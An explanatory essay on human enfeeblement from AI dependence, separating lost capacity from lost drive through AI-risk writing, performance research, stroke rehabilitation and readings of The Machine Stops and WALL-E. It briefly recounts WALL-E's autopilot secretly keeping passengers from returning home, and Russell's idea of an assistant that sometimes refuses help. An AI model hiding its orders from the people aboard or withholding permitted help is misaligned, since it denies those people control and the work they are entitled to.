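# Motivational enfeeblement versus loss of capacity in AI-dependent societies

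## Losing the capacity to act and losing the drive to act

Enfeeblement, in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is the weakening of people through reliance on machines. People can lose the capacity to act or the drive to act. For example, two doctors might work for years with software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans. One loses the capacity to find tumours without the software, even though she looks as carefully as ever. The other could still find them but loses the drive to look, because the software nearly always finds them first, and he signs whatever report it drafts. When the software fails, their patients face much the same risk.

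Real cases seldom show clearly whether people have lost the capacity to act or the drive to act. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling study of human dependence on AI, cites a finding about endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera. After they had worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks, their rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) was 21% lower when the AI was removed. The study presents this as a capability declining from disuse, which may well be right. But the rate could also fall if doctors who had got used to the AI's help searched less hard.

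Capacity is what a person or a society could do unaided if they tried. Drive is the readiness to start a task and keep at it without being forced. Performance is what people actually do, and it depends on capacity, drive and opportunity. If a hospital sends every scan straight to software, its doctors have no opportunity to read them, however skilled or motivated they are.

The word "unaided" in the definition separates capacity from what people achieve with a machine, which may be more than ever before. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of people who had built AI into their daily lives, one American participant called the help he got with data analysis a "bright light of relief", while many participants wondered whether their use of AI was eroding their capability in other areas. Drive is defined by what people do without being forced. A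 student who writes good essays only when an invigilator is watching has the capacity but shows little drive.

Drive also differs from incentive, which is what a person stands to gain by making an effort. A retired carpenter who goes on making chairs that nobody buys has plenty of drive but almost no incentive. An employer can change an incentive overnight, but the worker's wants may not change with it.

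Capacity and drive can each be present or absent, so there are four combinations. For a doctor whose software has just failed, they look like this:

| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Reads the scan herself and reads it well | Could read it, but waits for the software to come back |
| Unable | Studies the scan and misses the tumour | Does not try, and would miss it if she did |

Motivational enfeeblement is the loss of drive, whether or not capacity remains, so it covers both cases in the right-hand column. People who are able but unwilling to act are probably the easiest to overlook. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, may include some examples. One dependent user wrote of turning to AI "before actually thinking about the solution". Dependent users also saw themselves as capable but felt lost without a chatbot. If they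 are right about themselves, they have kept their capacity and stopped using it. But their own judgment is weak evidence that they have kept it, since a person can lose an unused skill without noticing.

The same four states apply to whole societies, but a society's state is not simply the sum of its members' states. A country needs only a few people who can run its power grid, so it can keep that capacity even if nearly all its citizens know nothing about the subject. Relying on a few specialists still requires some drive, because someone has to want to become the next one.

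### What writers on AI risk have meant by the word

The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed human enfeeblement among the long-term dangers from AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) reads the book as a warning about capacity. On this reading, machines take over more and more work, and people lose the knowledge and know-how that maintain their civilisation and end up as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

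Russell's own later remarks are broader than that. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he described a loss of capacity when he said that people do not want to depend on machines so heavily that they "lose their own capabilities and their own autonomy". In the same interview he also described a loss of drive. He called "a future where the human race has lost purpose" a disaster, and asked what culture could raise adults who "retain curiosity and autonomy and vigor". Speaking to CNN in 2023, he expressed a fear that covers both losses, that people would "lose the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything", and wondered what would become of "our motivation" once machines produce everything people benefit from. Russell plainly worries about both losses but does not separate them, perhaps because he expects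 them to happen together.

Critch and Krueger (2020) give the most explicit early definition of enfeeblement in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction. They list it as one of four hazardous social conditions and define it as people becoming "physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". "Mentally weaker" could cover a weakened will, but they propose monitoring a narrower set of traits, namely "attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, and interpersonal skills", along with physical health. Nearly all of these are measures of capacity. Attention span comes closest to an exception, since holding attention on a dull task takes willingness as well as skill. The consequence they worry about also involves lost capacity, because people and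 institutions whose decision-making is impaired might mismanage dangerous technologies that earlier generations left behind. These measures would not detect a problem in a population that kept all of these abilities but never chose to use them.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes enfeeblement in two ways. In the main text, it is a loss of capacity that "can occur if know-how erodes by delegating increasingly many important functions to machines", illustrated by the film *WALL-E*. The appendix gives an economic account in which AI does more and more work faster and cheaper, organisations cede control to keep up, displaced workers find it hard to get back in, and "humans could have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills". This argument is about incentives, and it leads to enfeeblement only if people learn mainly for what learning brings them. The appendix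 adds that people "would have less control of the future", which is a separate matter from their ability or motivation to act.

More recent writing still mostly mixes loss of capacity with loss of drive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which surveys AI dangers from present harms to extinction, defines enfeeblement as "the gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence on AI systems". In its account, people lose "skills, confidence, and judgment". Skills and judgment are part of capacity, while confidence is a belief about one's capacity and affects whether a person tries at all. Most of the mechanisms it describes, such as poorer spatial reasoning among people who navigate by GPS, concern capacity.

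*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers over several rounds and can revise its views. One of its risk categories, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people who feel disempowered, people who can no longer shape a fulfilling life, and people who become "cognitively enfeebled". An expert's high ranking for that category doesn't show which of these the expert fears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar but smaller mistake. It describes harm from delegation that takes away chances to practise and from users who "cease to engage in the reasoning" needed to judge a machine's output. It classifies both as loss of cognitive skills, although users who stop reasoning may still have the skill.

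The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts more emphasis on lost capacity than on lost drive, at least in Computer Weekly's summary. According to that summary, reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. Automation bias could come from losing either the ability or the drive to check.

Some authors focus on one of the two losses. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents at work and placed 1,782 of them (21.3%) under "Capability Erosion", the second most common category. In 97% of those, the agent was assisting a worker rather than replacing one. Because these are scenarios, the share doesn't measure how often skills erode in practice. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) treats loss of drive as a separate category, "Motivational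 Disengagement", based on 270 participants who described reduced initiative and growing reliance on AI for academic tasks. Of its two indicators, Initiative Loss clearly describes weakened drive, but Competence Doubt is harder to classify because a student who doubts her competence may actually be less competent. A 2026 Tech Policy Press essay, *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines. It's Cognitive Surrender*, also addresses drive when it describes AI as "dismantling the motivation architecture for learning". *Brainrot* (2026) pairs deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, with addiction. Addiction doesn't fit either loss well, since an addict has a strong drive towards one thing, often at the expense of others.

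Rousse comes nearest to drawing the distinction directly, and also poses the most serious difficulty for it. He argues that Russell's remedy, a culture of "autonomy, agency, and ability", misidentifies what is most at risk. The deeper danger is disengagement: people to whom nothing much matters any more. That sounds like loss of drive. Yet Rousse explains disengagement as "an erosion of our capacities to care", and breaks caring into four skills that people can cultivate:

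- receptivity, or being moved by something before calculating its usefulness
- articulation, or turning a vague unease into a concern that others can share
- commitment under uncertainty, which he also calls gumption
- coordination with others through requests, promises and mutual accountability

Going by Rousse's list, drive is not quite one more capacity, even if wanting things is a skill. Articulation and coordination are capacities in the ordinary sense, and a person can be good at either and not bother to use it. Receptivity and gumption bear on whether a person tries at all, whereas capacity is defined by what happens *if* a person tries. Rousse does give reason to suspect that drive needs exercise. On his account, a system that settles every ambiguity and picks the best option removes the occasions on which people practise caring. Drive could then fade from disuse much as a skill does,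 in which case the loss of drive and the loss of capacity would be different losses with a shared cause.

### Loss of power

People can be able and willing to act and still have no influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without machines suddenly seizing control. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, these systems no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate influence over them weakens too. People are then disempowered, which the paper defines as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

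People can lose power without becoming enfeebled. Skilled workers on strike have both capacity and drive, but they lose their leverage if their employer can quickly replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and even grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Conversely, an heir with neither capacity nor drive may hold a great deal of power, as long as the law protects their property.

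Critch and Krueger distinguished enfeeblement from loss of power at the outset, listing economic displacement as a separate hazard. Others have conflated the two. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) supports the gradual disempowerment thesis, but he describes "gradual de-skilling", in which people lose critical thinking, decision-making and even social care. This loss of capacity could occur even if citizens kept every formal power they have now.

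Power is also hard to define without including drive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency at a given time as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). Meaningful agency is people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Suppose citizens hold a veto over an AI-run administration but never bother to use it. They would score high on practical ability but low on effective influence. New voting rights would not help, because the citizens lack the drive to use the power they already have.

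People seem to feel the difference between personal capability and power. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, participants often felt that AI made them personally more able to act, but they rarely also felt "structural empowerment." One remark about the technology's course was "It's just going to happen."

### Different measurements, different remedies

Distinguishing the two losses matters in practice because a measurement or remedy that works for one can fail for the other. Numeracy tests and detection rates can measure a fall in capacity, but only if participants are trying. Drive shows in what people choose to do when they don't have to, and in how long they persist. A government that tracked only test scores could miss a collapse of drive. It could also see scores fall because people had stopped trying and wrongly conclude that they had lost the ability.

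Mistaking one loss for the other can also do harm. The doctor who can no longer see the tumour needs practice, with someone checking her answers. Urging her to trust her own eyes would endanger her patients. The doctor who has stopped looking would pass a refresher course, so taking one wouldn't help him. He needs a reason to look, or a job in which his looking makes a difference.

Russell suggests both sorts of remedy in his interview with 80,000 Hours. For lost capability, he imagines a well-designed machine that sometimes refuses to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. He offers no design for restoring lost purpose and turns instead to culture and education, asking how people would still make the effort to learn once the old incentives were gone.

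*The enrichment paradox* proposes a rule that is easier to write down. In its model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of human capability. Compelling people to practice is a sensible way to keep up a skill, but drive is readiness to act without compulsion. The doctor who has stopped looking might read the required fifth of his scans perfectly well and still sign the rest without looking.

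## How to tell the two losses apart

An employer who sees poor work needs to know whether the worker can't do better or isn't trying. Organisational psychologists' standard formula for this problem makes performance a function of ability and motivation, which roughly match capacity and drive. Victor Vroom wrote in 1964 that the effects of ability and motivation are "not additive but interactive". Textbooks repeated the claim for decades, although few studies had tested it directly. In 2018, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues pooled the available data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*.

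In the interactive version, performance is ability multiplied by motivation. If each is scored from 0 to 1, a worker with ability 0.8 and motivation 0.5 performs at 0.4. If motivation falls to zero, so does performance, no matter how able the worker is. In the additive version, performance is a weighted sum of the two, so strong ability can make up for weak motivation, and a given rise in motivation improves everyone's performance by the same amount.

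In *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, Blumberg and Pringle (1982) argued that existing theory predicted job performance poorly because it neglected the opportunity to perform. They proposed a model in which capacity, willingness and opportunity interact. The evidence for including opportunity is weaker than the idea's plausibility suggests. In *An Initial Test of a Theory of Individual Performance*, a questionnaire study of 213 college students, capacity and willingness interacted to predict grades, but opportunity had no significant effect, possibly because students at one stage of education have similar opportunities.

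### Adding or multiplying

Van Iddekinge and colleagues searched more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that seemed to have usable measures of ability, motivation and performance. None reported the statistics they needed, so they asked the original researchers for data. For the interaction between ability and motivation, they had 40 samples with 8,507 people.

A model that added the effects of ability and motivation predicted performance almost as well as a fuller model that also included their product, with correlations of .56 and .58. Of the variance that the fuller model explained, ability accounted for 60.1%, motivation for 30.5% and the interaction for 9.4%. The slope linking ability to performance was .22 at low motivation, .24 at average motivation and .25 at high motivation, a much smaller rise than we should see if ability and motivation multiplied.

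Critics answered with a thought experiment in which a strong man who is busy playing video games lifts no barbell, and neither does a paralysed man who wants to, so ability and motivation must multiply when either is zero. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, granted the point but replied that real organisations contain no such people, because employees with zero motivation "tend to quit or get fired". When they reanalysed their data using the critics' preferred method, the interaction was not significant in 90% of the analyses.

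The additive model of capacity and motivation and the worry about enfeeblement can both be right. The model fits the range of motivation found among people who keep their jobs. Writers on enfeeblement worry about people whom nobody would fire for failing to turn up, because machines do the work anyway. Their motivation could drift towards zero, and their remaining capacity would then make very little difference to what they do.

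The meta-analysis also found a correlation of only .07 between ability and motivation, so a person's score on one barely predicts their score on the other. Ability accounted for 83% of the explained variance in training and 71% in laboratory tasks, but only half in job performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues suggest that short tests show people at their best, while job ratings reflect what they usually do. (The difference may also arise partly because job studies relied more on supervisors' opinions.) A laboratory test of how well AI users work without AI will therefore tend to detect lost capacity and may miss much of the lost drive.

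### People who cannot bring themselves to try

The formula uses the notion of ability without explaining it. The simplest philosophical account of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the "conditional analysis", is that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Someone sitting still can stand, because she would stand if she tried. The definition of capacity as what people could do unaided if they tried is the same kind of account.

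A person can have an ability and still fail through bad luck. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, yet she surely has the ability. The philosopher Romy Jaster's version avoids this problem by asking whether a person succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Measuring capacity therefore requires counting successes over many cases, because one missed tumour shows very little about a doctor's capacity.

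The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific one. She is missing the opportunity that Blumberg and Pringle added to the formula.

Keith Lehrer raised a harder problem in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. His hand works, and he would take one if he chose to. But he can't bring himself to make that choice, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional analysis counts him as able, though most people would call him unable.

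Philosophers have tried to repair the conditional analysis in several ways. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the act reasonable, but the man in the example can't form the desire either. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person can do something if some "practically available" action would achieve it when tried, but they don't explain what makes taking a sweet available to most people and not to him. A third option is to split ability into a psychological and a non-psychological part and keep the conditional analysis only for the non-psychological part.

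That last option suits the distinction between capacity and drive. Capacity is then what a person would manage if he tried, and anything that keeps him from trying is a matter of drive. The drawback is that "loss of drive" covers two different people, one who would rather not act and one who can't bring himself to. On Rousse's view, caring is itself a capacity, so the second person has lost a capacity after all. The two also need different help. A better reason to act may be enough for someone who would rather not, but Lehrer's man, who can't bring himself to take a sweet, already has every ordinary reason to take one if he is hungry.

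There may be fewer people like Lehrer's man than philosophers assume. In *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Pickard (2013) argues that addicts, agoraphobics and kleptomaniacs keep the ability to act differently, and that standard clinical treatment counts against the idea of irresistible desires. In an interview with Meghan Winsby, Pickard said that the classic way to understand this ability is that the behaviour responds to incentives. This suggests that we can test for the ability by raising the incentive and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

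*Craving and Control* (2023) argues that addicts may have limited self-control despite the clinical evidence, and that a fair test must account for changes in whatever self-control depends on. A large enough reward might briefly suppress the man's aversion, in which case his taking the sweet would not prove that he could have taken it all along.

### An arm that can move but stays idle

Learned non-use after a stroke is a well-measured case of people not doing what they can do. Many patients stop using a weakened arm and go on neglecting it after much of its movement has returned.

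The idea came from experiments on monkeys. When surgeons cut the sensory nerves from one forelimb, the animal stopped using it, even though the nerves that drive its muscles were intact. *Aphasia therapy on a neuroscience basis* explains why. At first the loss of sensation depresses activity in the brain's motor areas and the limb can't move, so the animal learns that trying to use it tends to fail. Movement later becomes possible again, but by then the animal has stopped trying.

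Requiring someone to use an ability can show that they still have it. *Greater Reduction in Contralesional Hand Use After Frontoparietal Than Frontal Motor Cortex* describes experiments in which monkeys with damage to the motor cortex could, when they had to, climb with the impaired hand within days and grasp small pieces of food with it within weeks. Given a choice, they mostly used the other hand.

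Stroke researchers measure non-use in patients by the same comparison. Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022), in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke*, describe it as the gap between what patients can do on instruction and what they do when free to choose. The two sides of the gap need separate instruments:

- For capacity, the Wolf Motor Function Test has patients perform set tasks with the weak arm against the clock, such as lifting a paper clip, stacking checkers or turning a key in a lock.
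- For everyday use, the Motor Activity Log is an interview about how much and how well the patient uses that arm for daily activities at home, on scales from 0 to 5.
- As a check on the interview, some researchers secretly film patients, who have agreed to this beforehand, while leading them through activities that either arm could do.

People with the same capacity can differ widely in how much they use it. *Clinical value of assessing motor performance in postacute stroke patients* reports on four patients who all got the maximum score on a test of arm capacity. Sensors showed that one of them moved the impaired arm for 1,346 seconds per hour of sitting and another for only 326. Yet the more active patient reported using the arm rarely, while the less active one reported using it almost as much as before the stroke. *Quantification of daily upper arm use after stroke* also warns that self-reports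 often don't match actual use. If patients misjudge how often they move an arm, surveys that ask people whether AI has weakened their initiative may also be unreliable.

Constraint-induced movement therapy is meant to close the gap. Patients aim to wear a mitt or sling on the good arm for 90% of their waking hours over two weeks, and they practise with the weak arm for up to six hours each weekday. Therapists gradually make the tasks harder and have patients sign contracts about using the weak arm at home.

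Taub, Uswatte and colleagues (2006), in *A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy for Upper Extremity After Stroke*, tested the therapy with 41 people who had had strokes an average of 4.5 years earlier. The placebo group spent the same amount of time with therapists on fitness, mental games and relaxation. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function*, ran a larger trial at seven American institutions, with 222 people who had had a first stroke three to nine months earlier. The comparison group received usual care, which for about half meant no further treatment.

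| Trial and group | Seconds per task, before and after | Arm use in daily life (0–5), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Taub and colleagues, therapy | 5.3 → 3.0 | 1.3 → 3.1 |
| Taub and colleagues, placebo | 4.1 → 4.6 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Wolf and colleagues, therapy | 19.3 → 9.3 | 1.21 → 2.13 |
| Wolf and colleagues, usual care | 24.0 → 17.7 | 1.15 → 1.65 |

The "after" figures come from the end of treatment in the smaller trial and from 12 months later in the larger one. The daily-use score in the smaller trial mainly measures how well patients used the arm, and partly how much. The secret filming in that trial supported the interviews. Scores from the filming rose from 0.8 to 1.5 out of 4 in the therapy group and fell from 1.0 to 0.9 in the placebo group.

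Taub and colleagues found a very large gain in everyday use and a moderate one in motor ability. They argue that therapy quickly lifts a learned inhibition, while better movement requires slower learning. This fits the view that much of the original deficit was not a lack of capacity. The larger trial supports that view less clearly, because task times also halved. Its result for everyday use is also somewhat fragile. Only 169 of the 222 patients returned at 12 months, and when Wolf and colleagues assumed no change in the missing patients, the advantage in amount of use shrank from 0.43 to 0.33 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

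Restraint alone may not be enough to reverse learned non-use. *Principles of Neurorehabilitation After Stroke Based on Motor Learning* calls the full therapy the most successful treatment, but cites a meta-analysis that found no pooled effect from forced use of the weak arm alone. Confidence seems to matter too. *Use It and Improve It or Lose It* lists low confidence among the likely causes of non-use, for example in a patient who has spilled hot coffee on someone. Ballester and colleagues describe an experiment in which a virtual-reality system secretly reduced patients' errors. The patients credited themselves with the success and then chose the weak arm more often.

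The therapy suits only about 15% of stroke cases because patients must already have some movement in the wrist and fingers. The comparison with AI is also limited, since a patient who reaches for a cup with the good hand still wants the cup. The patient has become less ready to use the weak arm when an easier means is available, and a worker who hands a task to a machine may be in the same position. A person who doesn't use a skill therefore hasn't necessarily lost drive in general.

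### Testing at two levels of stakes

The stroke researchers' comparison can be applied to other work by replacing the instruction to use the weak arm with a strong reason to do well. School psychologists do something similar with pupils who hand in poor work. *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions* describes a 2004 study by Duhon and colleagues, who offered pupils a reward for reaching a set level. Pupils who then did well probably had the skill and needed motivation, while those who still did badly probably needed teaching. *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, a handout for schools, gives a rule for telling the two apart. A gain of 15% or more with a reward suggests a motivation problem, a smaller gain suggests a skill problem, and a large gain that still leaves the pupil below the cut-off suggests both.

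To apply the idea to AI, a hospital or firm would test its staff without AI at ordinary stakes and again at high stakes, using fresh cases of equal difficulty. It would run both tests before staff start relying on AI and again afterwards. The high-stakes score estimates capacity, and the gap between the two scores estimates how much performance people lose by not trying their hardest.

Suppose a group of doctors diagnoses cases without help, with these invented results:

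| Cases solved per 100 | Ordinary stakes | High stakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| After AI | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Change | −20 | −14 | +6 |

The doctors' everyday performance has fallen by 20 points, from 80 to 60. Their capacity has fallen by 14, from 84 to 70. The other 6 points are a loss of drive, because the doctors used to perform 4 points below their best and now perform 10 below it.

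The earlier measurement is essential. Under the school rule, the later scores alone would suggest a loss of motivation because they show a 17% gain (from 60 to 70), although most of the decline is in capacity. If nobody took the earlier measurement in time, scores from similar doctors who never used AI could replace it, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

This subtraction assumes that the effects of capacity and drive are additive. If they multiply instead, the split changes a little. The doctors performed at 95% of their capacity before AI (80 out of 84) and 86% afterwards (60 out of 70). That fall in effort lowers performance by 6.7 points if applied to their present capacity and by 8 if applied to their former capacity, so lost capacity still accounts for most of the 20-point decline.

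The number of cases matters more than the choice of formula. With 100 independent cases in each of the four cells, the 6-point estimate for drive has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. About 830 cases per cell would bring the standard error down to 3 points.

Routine work and unannounced checks are better for measuring performance at ordinary stakes, because people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, which would hide a loss of drive. The ordinary incentives must also stay the same. If the hospital has meanwhile stopped reading the doctors' reports, a wider gap between ordinary and high-stakes scores may show only that the doctors now gain less from making an effort.

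### Where the test goes wrong

High stakes may not draw out full effort, in which case the test would count lost drive as lost capacity. A bonus means little to someone who no longer cares about money or reputation, and Lehrer's man might refuse the sweet at any price. If the doctors could have solved 78 cases after AI but made only enough effort to solve 70, their capacity fell by 6 points and drive accounts for the other 14, the reverse of the split in the table. Clinicians have a similar problem with tests of memory and reasoning. Sturm (2024) notes in *Validating a Points-Based Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task* that validity checks can establish whether a person made an adequate effort, but not which component of effort was lacking.

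Anxiety can also lower scores when the stakes are high. If it lowers the doctors' high-stakes scores by 5 points both before and after AI, the error cancels out and the estimated fall in capacity is still 14. But people used to a machine's help may be more nervous without it. If anxiety lowers the doctors' scores by 5 points only afterwards, their true capacity is 75, so they have really lost 9 points of capacity and 11 of drive. Testing at several different stakes would help to reveal both errors. A score that is still rising at the highest stakes suggests that people could do better, while one that rises and then drops suggests anxiety.

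Even a perfect score on a high-stakes test shows only how people handle tasks they are given. Drive also includes readiness to start, and a doctor might diagnose every assigned case diligently but never look into anything unasked. To measure that readiness, a test must give people a real choice about whether to act, as in the experiments on AI users that record how often people skip problems.

Finally, the test can separate lost drive from lost capacity on the day of measurement, but it can't show what caused the loss. Low drive leads to less practice, which lowers capacity later. Stroke patients seem to follow this path. In a reanalysis of the larger therapy trial that Ballester and colleagues describe, patients whose arm function was below about 3.5 on a 5-point scale after treatment tended to use the arm less a year later, while most of those above it used the arm more. The doctors' 14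 points of lost capacity could likewise have begun as a loss of interest. If repeated tests show the gap between ordinary-stakes and high-stakes scores widening first, and the high-stakes score falling only months later, lost drive probably came before lost capacity.

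## What The Machine Stops and WALL-E show of each loss

Writers often illustrate enfeeblement with Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) or the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008). In Forster's story, people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds, washes and entertains them. In *WALL-E*, humanity lives on a spaceship where robots do everything. Characters in both works have lost capacity, drive or both, but in some of the best-known scenes it is harder than it looks to tell which, because the answer depends on what a character could do if he tried.

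In *The Machine Stops*, Vashti lectures on music from her armchair and is content. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants to see the stars from the surface of the earth, where everyone believes that people can't survive. He finds his own way out, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back. Years later the Machine breaks down, and the people who depend on it die. Kuno tells his mother that the Machine "has paralysed our bodies and our wills", which describes a loss of both capacity and motivation.

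### What people underground can no longer do

In *The Machine Stops*, as Vashti boards an air-ship to visit Kuno, the man in front of her drops his copy of the Book, the manual that tells people which button to press for every need. At home the floor would lift it back to him, but here it stays on the ground. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm "to see how they had failed him". The passengers board without it, and Vashti treads on its pages.

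Forster probably meant the dropped Book to show lost capacity. But the man never tries to pick it up, so we can't be sure he is too weak. He may have lived so long with floors that lift things for him that bending down doesn't occur to him. Still, he has a fairly strong reason to pick it up, since Vashti kisses her own copy and the accident upsets everyone, and that counts somewhat in favour of weakness.

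Some of the physical weakness in *The Machine Stops* comes from selection rather than disuse. The authorities examine every infant at birth and kill those who promise to be strong. They also refuse Kuno's request to become a father because they don't want more people of his type. A population selected this way would be weak even if everyone exercised. The narrator's ironic justification is that an athlete would be unhappy underground because he would long for trees to climb and rivers to bathe in. The killings therefore remove both strong bodies and the desires that go with them, so we can learn little from them about what reliance on machines does by itself.

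The loss of knowledge in *The Machine Stops* is a better example. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full instructions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion of them. Forster adds that the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. Each worker may be excellent at his own job even though the society can no longer repair the Machine, so testing workers individually would not reveal the problem. It becomes obvious only when the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself.

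By then it is too late to learn. As the light dims and the air turns foul, people talk of emergency measures, and someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn about the central power station, which is in France. Forster doesn't say whether any of them did. Most people spend their strength praying to their Books. Even eager students would have had to learn how a distant machine worked before it stopped supplying their air, with no living teacher who fully understood it.

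### What they no longer want to do

When Kuno first asks his mother to visit, she opens the wall of her room, sees the tunnel to the transport system and feels "the terrors of direct experience". She shrinks back and tells him she is unwell. Later she remembers him as a baby, worries about his hint that "something tremendous" may happen, and tries again. This time the first stage is "perfectly easy". A car with armchairs like her own takes her to a lift, and she totters into it.

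Vashti could presumably have made the journey the first time, so this is the story's clearest case of capacity without drive. Her case also resembles a test at two levels of stakes, because the journey stayed the same while her reason for making it grew stronger. Her aversion gives way to a good enough reason, unlike that of Lehrer's man, who can't bring himself to touch a red sweet.

Vashti still has plenty of drive. She knows several thousand people, prepares lectures, answers many messages and complains that she has no time. She wants ideas, so on the flight she has the attendant cover the window when the Himalayas give her "no ideas". But the range of things she will make an effort for has shrunk, and nothing left in it would help her survive without the Machine.

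The abolition of respirators shows the same narrowing across a whole society. People need respirators to visit the surface, but hardly anyone wants to go. When the authorities abolish them, only a few lecturers object, and even they give in after finding they can assemble a lecture on the sea from earlier ones. At the end of the story, people in the dark tunnels want to get out and are yelling for the respirators they gave up years earlier, when they saw no use for them.

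People's response to the Machine's growing defects is harder to classify. Gasping sighs spoil the music, the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain bitterly at first, then get used to each fault and forget it. Forster blames their subservience. But he also shows that complaining is useless, because the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to forward every complaint to a Central Committee that accepts none from individuals. Someone who stops complaining under those conditions may no longer care about the music, or may still care but see no point in complaining.

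When the beds stop appearing, people protest all over the world, so a serious enough failure can still rouse them. They first want to find and punish whoever is meddling with the Machine. Nobody offers to mend it or knows enough to do so.

The air-ship's attendant, a minor character, suggests that some kinds of work protect people. She has to speak to passengers face to face, and Forster thinks this may have given her "a certain roughness and originality of manner". When Vashti swerves away from a sunbeam, the attendant puts out a hand to steady her, which outrages Vashti because people no longer touch. But the protection is limited, since the attendant has forgotten the name of the white stuff on the Himalayas when she is asked about it.

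Kuno recovers the most. He starts by walking the railway platform outside his room until he is tired, then walks the platforms on each level up to the top. After finding a gap that leads to an old ventilation shaft, he exercises his arms daily until he can hang by his hands and hold his pillow at arm's length for many minutes, and then he climbs out. His early progress also makes him want more, because once he has regained a sense of distance he can't rest.

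Drive can therefore restore some capacity, at least in someone like Kuno. But he "was possessed of a certain physical strength", apparently from birth, in a society that kills strong infants, so his neighbours might have gained much less from pacing the same platforms. His recovery is also partial. He climbs with a respirator and food tablets from the Machine, and believes that he, and perhaps his whole generation, could not do without such things.

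### The passengers of the Axiom

In *WALL-E*, the corporation Buy n Large evacuates people from a garbage-covered Earth on what is supposed to be a five-year cruise. Seven hundred years later, the passengers of the starliner Axiom are still aboard, lying in hovering chairs and looking at screens while robots bring them whatever they want. An autopilot called AUTO runs the ship under a secret order never to return. Then WALL-E, a small waste-compacting robot, finds a living plant on Earth, which means people can go home.

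The passengers' bodies in WALL-E have weakened. In a row of portraits, each captain is more bloated than the one before, and AUTO is always in the background. Reliance on robots is only one cause. In a recorded message, the corporation's chief executive warns of "some slight bone loss" from microgravity and recommends a few laps of the jogging track, which the captain didn't know existed.

In CinemaBlend's interview *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, the film's director said he got the idea from a NASA adviser, who told him that astronauts on long flights could lose bone and never get it back. He added that people would also sink into this state if technology made it easy never to get up and they had no "reason to do anything any more". Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs*, an essay on films about AI, also combines microgravity with the lack of any need to act.

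Discover's *WALL-E's Right* points out that real astronauts also lose muscle and bone. They are motivated people who exercise strenuously to limit the loss. A passenger who did all her own chores on the Axiom might weaken too, so the bodies in the film are poor evidence of what convenience does to people.

The passengers never acquired the capacity to walk, so strictly speaking they haven't lost it. Stanton calls them "big babies" and mentions neoteny, the persistence of juvenile features in adults. Their condition is closer to never-skilling, in which people fail to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during the years when they would have learned it. The same is true of Vashti, who has lived with the hum of the Machine since birth. In both works, society has lost capacities that its present members never had.

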